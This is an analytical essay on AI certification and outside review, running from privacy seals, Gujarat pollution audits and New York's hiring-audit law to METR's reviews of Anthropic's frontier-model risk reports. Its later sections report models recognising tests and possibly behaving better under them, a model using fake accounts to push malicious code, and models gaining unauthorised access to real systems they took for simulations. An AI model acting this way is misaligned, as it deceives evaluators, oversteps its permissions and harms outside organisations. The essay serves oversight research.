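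Malta's scheme was the most concrete. It certified a system for a specific use and usually required two pieces of software, a "harness" to handle specified failures and a "forensic node" to log the system's activity. A government authority reviewed each application, and an accredited auditor then confirmed it. In the Danish scheme, one organisation would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits. Its income would come from the applicants' fees.

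None of the seven certified the development process. Cihon and colleagues saw this as a gap, because much of what outsiders can't observe concerns that process. They also worried that technical criteria would go out of date. They advised certifiers to emphasise lasting criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and to plan for changes to the technical ones. An expert committee could review the technical criteria periodically, or the scheme could expire unless somebody updated it.

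A certifier who avoided every criterion that might become outdated would end up assessing developers' good intentions rather than how well their systems work. For example, a requirement to train engineers in ethics will stay useful longer than any particular test of an image classifier, but meeting it is much weaker evidence that the classifier can read a stop sign in the rain.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, has since closed the process gap. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside body can then certify that the organisation meets these requirements.

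An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, not the performance of any product. As with AMLAS, two companies could follow the same process and end up with classifiers of very different quality. A customer could reasonably conclude from the certificates that somebody at each company is responsible for investigating errors, but would need test results to find out which classifier is better.

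### Who applies matters as much as who passes

Imagine a scheme that passes 95% of sound firms and 40% of unsound ones. If half of the applicants are sound, the share of certified firms that are sound is

(0.5 × 95%) / (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40%) ≈ 70%.

If three in four applicants are unsound, it falls to

(0.25 × 95%) / (0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 40%) ≈ 44%.

A certificate can lose value because of who applies for it, even if the quality of the assessors stays the same. Economists call this adverse selection. It is a particular danger for voluntary schemes, since a firm with a good reputation may not need a certificate, while a firm with something to hide may want one badly.

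A certificate can even become a warning sign. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, shows that a seal should raise a customer's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

or in words, if trustworthy firms are more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. These probabilities include the decision to apply. Take 1,000 firms, half of them sound, and suppose that 100 sound firms and 300 unsound ones apply to the scheme above. It certifies 95 sound firms (19% of all sound firms) and 120 unsound ones (24%). Among the 785 firms without a certificate, 52% are sound, so a customer would do better to choose one of those.

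### Privacy seals on websites

Edelman used this test on TRUSTe, the best-known American seller of privacy seals for websites. The study compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million other popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

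| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without one | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant after controls for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison included only sites with forms or downloads, which can fail more of the tests. The members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members was untrustworthy in January 1998, and 3.4% of 1,554 were by January 2006, although this comparison uses each site's later rating to judge its earlier behaviour.

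TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something before being certified. Both statements could be true without rebutting the criticism. The hypothetical scheme above rejects 46% of its applicants, and its certified firms are still worse than the rest.

Adverse selection may not be the whole explanation, because SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. After a tester entered an email address on one TRUSTe member site, the address received 485 emails a week from many different senders. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, and TRUSTe did not limit the volume of email. The site may have met TRUSTe's criteria in full, which would make it a case of means-ends decoupling. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users treat a seal as a general sign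 of good conduct regardless of the small print.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, investigated applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. Edelman presents this as a sign that stricter checks help. The counts are too small to establish this, since about 7 untrustworthy sites would be expected at the uncertified rate, and 3 or fewer would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect of the BBBOnLine seal was negative, though not statistically significant. The scheme also had a backlog of applications and later closed to new applicants.

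Voluntary AI seals resemble TRUSTe's in that the applicant pays, the certifier loses income by refusing, and most customers can't check the result. The finding about who applies may hold better for labels aimed at the general public than for AI systems sold to hospitals or banks, which have their own experts and can ask for the assessor's report.

### Changing how auditors are paid

The conflict of interest is easier to study when someone can change how auditors are paid. In Gujarat, India, factories that might cause heavy pollution had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 factories.

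Under the existing system, auditors already needed qualifications, couldn't serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, and many auditors were apparently not taking them.

For about half of the factories, the researchers changed four things together:

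1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The research team also repeated measurements at some of the factories under the old system and found widespread false reporting. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

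Duflo and colleagues found that false reports of this kind fell by about 80% under the new arrangement, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms. The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

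The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, since without checks an auditor could simply pocket a higher fee, and an auditor who wants the factory's business next year might accept the risk of an occasional check. Repeating even one reading in five can deter falsification, because an auditor who falsified ten readings would have only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them was repeated.

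The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. However, the incentive is the same wherever an AI developer chooses and pays its assessor, and random assignment would be possible for most kinds of AI audit. Repeat measurements would work well for test results. A second laboratory could run the same version of a sign classifier on the same images, which is easier than remeasuring a chimney whose emissions may vary from day to day. Judgements, such as whether a safety case is convincing, are much harder to repeat because two honest reviewers may disagree.

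The reports in Gujarat also had consequences. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. Truthful audits of AI systems might change less if nobody acts on them.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

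The main statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

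For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the audits as a job seeker might, with up to 30 minutes for each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report might use no such tool, or might have concluded that a manager's opinion carries more weight than the software's score. Outsiders can't tell whether such an employer is complying, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

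The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But *Null Compliance* also reports that auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Declining could be a sensible legal decision, because the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help somebody win a discrimination case.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because one audit can contain many ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. The later study also covered many more audits.

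More worryingly, Gerchick and colleagues found that the sex or race of some applicants was missing in 83% of the audits. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and that the auditor leaves out 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be (45/120)/0.5 = 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8 under the same worst-case assumption. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others.

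Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there is too little historical data, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the scores. For tools that score people, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. With random scores, that share will be about half for every group, so the ratios between groups will be close to 1 however biased the tool is, and the audit provides no evidence about the tool.

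Official supervision did little to correct these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. The city agency found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Enforcement also depended on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

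These findings concern AI directly, but they come from a law with unusual weaknesses. A scheme with a public register, a required level of performance and a clear rule about which tools it covers would avoid several of these weaknesses. None of those changes would stop employers from choosing lenient auditors, the problem that the Gujarat experiment addressed.

### Labels change what people trust

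Certification can influence customers only if they notice and believe it. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others chosen to match the census. Participants considered six uses of AI, three with high stakes (medical diagnosis, hiring and loans) and three with low stakes (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison). The researchers showed them the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

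The label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. Interviewees strongly preferred independent audits. They thought a label could ease their worries about privacy, but less so about how well the AI worked. They also pointed out that "fair" can mean different things.

The survey measured answers about imaginary situations, and people might pay less attention to a label when they are in a hurry to get a loan. Scharowski and colleagues also did not test whether people can tell a rigorous label from a lax one. If they can't, a persuasive label makes a bad scheme more harmful. In the earlier example with 1,000 firms, half of customers who choose at random end up with an unsound firm. If the certificate persuades all of them to choose certified firms, the share who end up with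 an unsound firm rises to 56%.

### Who has to certify under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require a provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and attach the CE mark before selling it in the EU. The type of system determines who does the assessment. Any outside assessor must be a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated for this work.

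| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | The provider | December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | August 2028 |

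Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 set these dates, replacing the original ones of August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the products. A road-sign classifier in a car mostly falls outside this system, because the EU approves vehicles under separate legislation.

Cihon and colleagues expected the Act to require third-party assessment of high-risk systems and leave self-certification for low-risk ones, which is how they describe the European Commission's 2020 proposal. Under the final Act, however, the developer of a hiring tool assesses its own product. They rated self-certification low for accuracy because of the conflict of interest, and said it would need strong penalties after the fact to work. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, but authorities have to discover a false declaration before they can punish it. New York's experience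 suggests that reading what companies publish will not be enough to find false declarations.

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has formally recognised. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This matters because the Act's wording is general and the standards for data and bias are still unfinished. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so certification to it doesn't bring the presumption.

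Missing standards have opposite effects on the two groups of listed systems. A provider of face recognition can no longer assess its own system and must go to a notified body, while a provider of hiring software still does its own assessment but must decide alone what the law requires. The delay gives the standards bodies more time, but it also means nobody has to assess a hiring tool under the Act for another 16 months.

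New York requires an independent auditor to audit hiring software but does not require any particular result, whereas the EU requires a result but does not require an independent auditor.

### Britain's market for assurance

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its government hopes that a private market will provide much of the checking. In September 2025 it published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. The roadmap begins with a plan to bring together professional and standards bodies to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, as steps towards professional certification. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

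Cihon and colleagues gave their lowest ratings to the certification of individuals, but they were considering courses for executives and the public. Certifying assessors is more promising, because a scheme for AI systems can only be as accurate as the people who examine them. Cihon and colleagues thought existing European notified bodies lacked expertise in AI. But skills alone would not remove the temptation to please a paying client. The auditors in Gujarat gave in to it despite having degrees in engineering and chemistry.

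In October 2026 BSI, the national standards body, launched AI certification schemes. They are too new for anyone to know whether certified systems or companies differ from uncertified ones. BSI could help answer this by publishing how many applicants fail and why, which would also show whether the schemes attract mostly strong or weak applicants.

### Is independent certification worth the cost?

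Supporters of independent certification had better evidence in 2026 than when the first AI schemes appeared. New York's law produced very little information because it left companies to decide whether it applied to them. Customers say they want independent checks. The results from Gujarat show that outside auditors can become much more truthful when the companies they examine no longer choose or pay them. A certificate can also save money if one good assessment replaces separate inspections by a hundred customers.

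The case against certification is that it adds cost and false comfort. Assessment fees and paperwork are a greater burden for a firm with five employees than for one with 50,000. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which companies with higher revenues adopted standards more thoroughly because they could afford to. Small developers with sound products might therefore not apply, making the pool of applicants worse. False comfort is the more serious objection. TRUSTe's seal appeared on sites that were worse than average, and people seem willing to trust an AI label without knowing how the certifier awarded it.

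Which side is right depends largely on how often assessors catch unsound applicants. In the earlier example, three in four applicants are unsound, and assessors pass 40% of those and 95% of the sound ones. If stricter assessors passed only 10% of the unsound applicants, the share of certified firms that are sound would rise from 44% to 76%. If they also passed only 80% of the sound applicants, the share would still be 73%. One sound applicant in five would then pay for an assessment and be refused a certificate, so such a scheme would need an appeal process.

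Certifiers find it hard to stay strict when applicants can switch to a competitor. A regulator could address this by assigning assessors, paying them from a common fund and having someone else repeat a sample of their tests. This would cost more than a review of documents, and for a music recommender the cost might exceed the harm prevented. The extra expense is much easier to justify for software that decides who gets a job interview or a loan, because the people affected usually didn't choose the product and can't test it themselves.

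## Outside reviews of general-purpose models

Most of the earlier methods need a fixed operational domain, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. An assessor knows which results to check for a hiring tool because the tool does one job. People use a general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude to write poems, repair payroll software and ask about a rash, and nobody can list all its uses in advance.

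General-purpose models also lack a full specification. Developers want a model to be helpful and do no harm, but whether an answer about drug doses is harmful depends on who is asking and why. The developer also holds most of the evidence, including the weights, training records and usage logs. An outsider with ordinary access can only send the model questions and read its replies.

Reviewers also have little time. METR, an American non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, published evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Developers also use new models for their own work before selling them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one, Model 2, that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, so a check at the point of sale would miss it.

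Reviewers have mostly narrowed the question to whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which doesn't require defining good output for tasks such as writing poetry.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the assurance case to advanced AI in a 2024 paper, *Safety Cases*. A developer can argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, or that it wouldn't cause one even if it could. Most real safety cases combine these arguments.

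Arguing that a model is unable to do something is the simplest approach while models are weak, but it gets harder as they improve. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities because there were too few tasks that it failed. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

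Safeguards include filters on a model's answers, monitors that check its work, and limits on which systems it can reach. Assessors can test safeguards by trying to get past them, but a safeguard also has to be switched on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors over the 11 months ending in April 2026. Attacking the filters in a laboratory wouldn't have revealed this, because the filters themselves may have worked perfectly.

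Trust is the hardest of the three to support because the developer has to predict how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity to do harm, and nobody can safely create many such opportunities to test it.

### The argument that METR reviewed

Anthropic first tried this kind of argument in 2025, as practice for later obligations under its safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

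Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Kind of argument |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Inability |
| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low | Trust |
| Severe, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely | Trust |
| Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations is low | Trust |
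| Safeguards are likely to prevent or limit a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in some situations | Safeguards |
| They are somewhat likely to do so if unknown misalignment is general | Safeguards |
| Anthropic has analysed the possible threats well enough | Completeness |
| The risk that somebody deliberately built misalignment into a model is low | Security |

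The third claim relies heavily on combining weak evidence. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four sub-claims, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own. The sub-claims are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a model has such a flaw, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of the four lines of evidence would halve the odds on its own. If the four are independent, together they lower the odds to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. But if they share a weakness, such as models behaving better whenever they notice a test, all four might lower the odds little more than one would, to about 1 to 8, or 11%. Experience with earlier models could easily have this weakness, because much of it presumably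 comes from similar tests.

Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may have caught mistakes, but it is hardly independent evidence of whether Claude is trustworthy.

### Agreement for a different reason

METR published its review of this argument on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal version of the risk report, which included examples omitted from the public version, and assessed Anthropic's reasoning and evidence without running new tests. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

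METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low in July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

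METR concluded, in effect, that the models weren't yet dangerous enough for the weaknesses in Anthropic's safety work to matter much, though someone who read only the verdict could take it as an endorsement of that work. A verdict based on limited ability also goes out of date quickly. Mythos 5.1 had already come out by the time METR published, and somebody has to make the case again for each more capable model. If the safeguards and alignment evidence don't improve, METR's reason for agreeing will eventually no longer hold.

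The same thing had happened in May, when METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own later tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

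An outside review of this kind can judge whether the risk is acceptable and whether the developer has shown that it is. METR's answers to these two questions differed in both reviews, so a certificate that recorded only "reviewed by METR, risk low" would have left out the more worrying finding.

### How much the reviewers can see

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic varied a good deal within ten weeks.

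| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | How well Mythos 5.1 can do AI research | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and a few tests over 10 business days | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| 20 October | The argument about misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto it or redact any part |
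| 5 November | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information |

METR (2026) did the September evaluation under an unpaid agreement, which removes the fee that tempted auditors in Gujarat. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything, and a company could stop inviting a reviewer whose findings it dislikes.

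On 15 October, Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis. The October review of misalignment predates these terms, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected future terms to differ.

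METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic had set that threshold itself and had revised it since its previous report. An applicant that writes the criteria, changes them and judges its own compliance gives weaker assurance than one that meets a standard set by somebody else.

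Readers outside the company could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations found the evidence hard to interpret and remained very uncertain about what it meant.

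Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early for much outside review to be an audit in the usual sense. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore recommends that outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

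Anthropic's redactions show how hard outside review is. The reason for them is plausible, since helping competitors build more powerful models faster could increase the risk. The redactions also benefit Anthropic commercially, and only someone who has read the full text can judge which were necessary.

### When a model suspects a test

All of these reviews depend to some extent on tests, and tests of behaviour assume that a model will act the same way in use. That assumption is increasingly open to doubt. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

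If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, the rule of three would normally support a claim that it misbehaves at most 0.3% of the time. But if the model considered that it was being tested in 960 of them, only the other 40 provide evidence about its behaviour when that thought doesn't arise, and the upper limit for those situations is about 7%. Even this limit assumes that the 40 tests resemble real use, when they may be the ones that offered little incentive to misbehave.

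The 7% figure is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave well either way. Assessors can compare the model's behaviour when it does and doesn't mention the possibility of a test, and they can build tests from records of real use. Neither method is conclusive, because a model might suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

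This was already METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March 2026, when it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic accepts that the problem exists. In its August risk report, the company lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic and the UK institute have also drawn different conclusions from similar results. During one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested and newer models better behaved, but disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. More tests like these can't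 settle the disagreement, since good results would fit either explanation. Records from real use would be more informative, if the monitoring is good enough to catch bad behaviour.

### Real systems mistaken for simulations

Mistaking a real system for a simulated one can do immediate damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released versions, which is normal for such tests.

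Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The misconfiguration therefore doesn't fully explain the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic had attributed them to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals. The company later retreated from this position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

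A model that treats its situation as a possible test may behave better than it would in use, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. A model that treats its situation as a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anyone interpreting the test should still count this as evidence of a real danger, because a model at work may also wrongly treat its actions as having no consequences, and attackers may even tell it that they have none.

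Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three cases. While assembling material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January 2026. METR's request for records therefore led Anthropic to find a gap in its own investigation before METR had analysed anything.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have read that much text themselves, but Claude was again judging the conduct of Claude models, and any blind spot they share could affect the result. As with automatic screening of datasets, people should also check a random sample of the transcripts Claude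 cleared.

### Four levels of assurance

The public usually can't tell whether an outside review of a model involved a week of questions or months inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads a non-profit that promotes such audits.

At **Level 1**, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. They have limited access and rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they can offer only limited confidence. **Level 2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and it also covers the company's wider practices. **Levels 3 and 4** are for readers who need to rule out deception by the company. Level 4, the highest, requires continuous verification that would work even if the company actively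 tried to mislead the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of the time at Level 1. They recommended Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers (those that build the most capable models) and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these developers. They thought the top two levels would need further research.

METR's October review fits Level 1 at best, because it relied on a single document that Anthropic had written. The near-employee access that Anthropic announced that month looks more like Level 2, but it involves only one developer and one reviewer, and that reviewer had looked mainly at misalignment and the automation of research. The arrangement is not close to Level 4. A company could probably hide a model from reviewers who use the company's own computers and search its own records. Cryptographic commitments and secure hardware could make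 that harder, although proofs of training don't yet work for models of this size.

Brundage and colleagues accept that much of the evidence will remain confidential and want auditors with deep access to vouch for it, while Cotra wants outsiders to see enough to judge the auditors. Anthropic's redactions suggest that outsiders will have to rely on auditors for some of the most important evidence, which makes it more important to know who chose the auditors and what they could not see.

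### What law and agreements require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026, and the annual audits will begin in 2028.

Anthropic brought out three versions of Mythos in about six months, so an annual audit can't examine every model before release. Auditors will probably have to concentrate on whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which is useful, especially if it catches safeguards that aren't running. But a company can follow weak procedures faithfully. The first audits are also more than a year away, and at the present rate several more generations of models will come out before then.

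A second route is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), developers are to monitor risks and set up internal controls, and outside auditors or evaluators are to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams then deal with the problems they find, supervised by an independent board committee.

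Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the commitments into regulation.

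The most detailed criticism of the audit requirement comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance services. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) writes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One developer might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks.

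Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on assessors' work. Schellman would probably benefit from such rules, particularly if they favoured accredited firms, but the audits in Gujarat and New York showed that the objection is sound.

It is harder to say who should qualify. Accountants and security auditors know how to check whether a company's controls work as described, but may not know how to recognise a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. METR has that expertise, but a rule requiring conventional accreditation could exclude it. Desai accepts that both kinds of knowledge are necessary. One new service combines them by pairing SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of the company's AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter.

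As an easier first step, the accord's signatories could let every assessor publish the same details that METR disclosed about its reviews of Anthropic: what evidence it saw, what power the company had over the text, and which conclusions depended on passages that the company removed.
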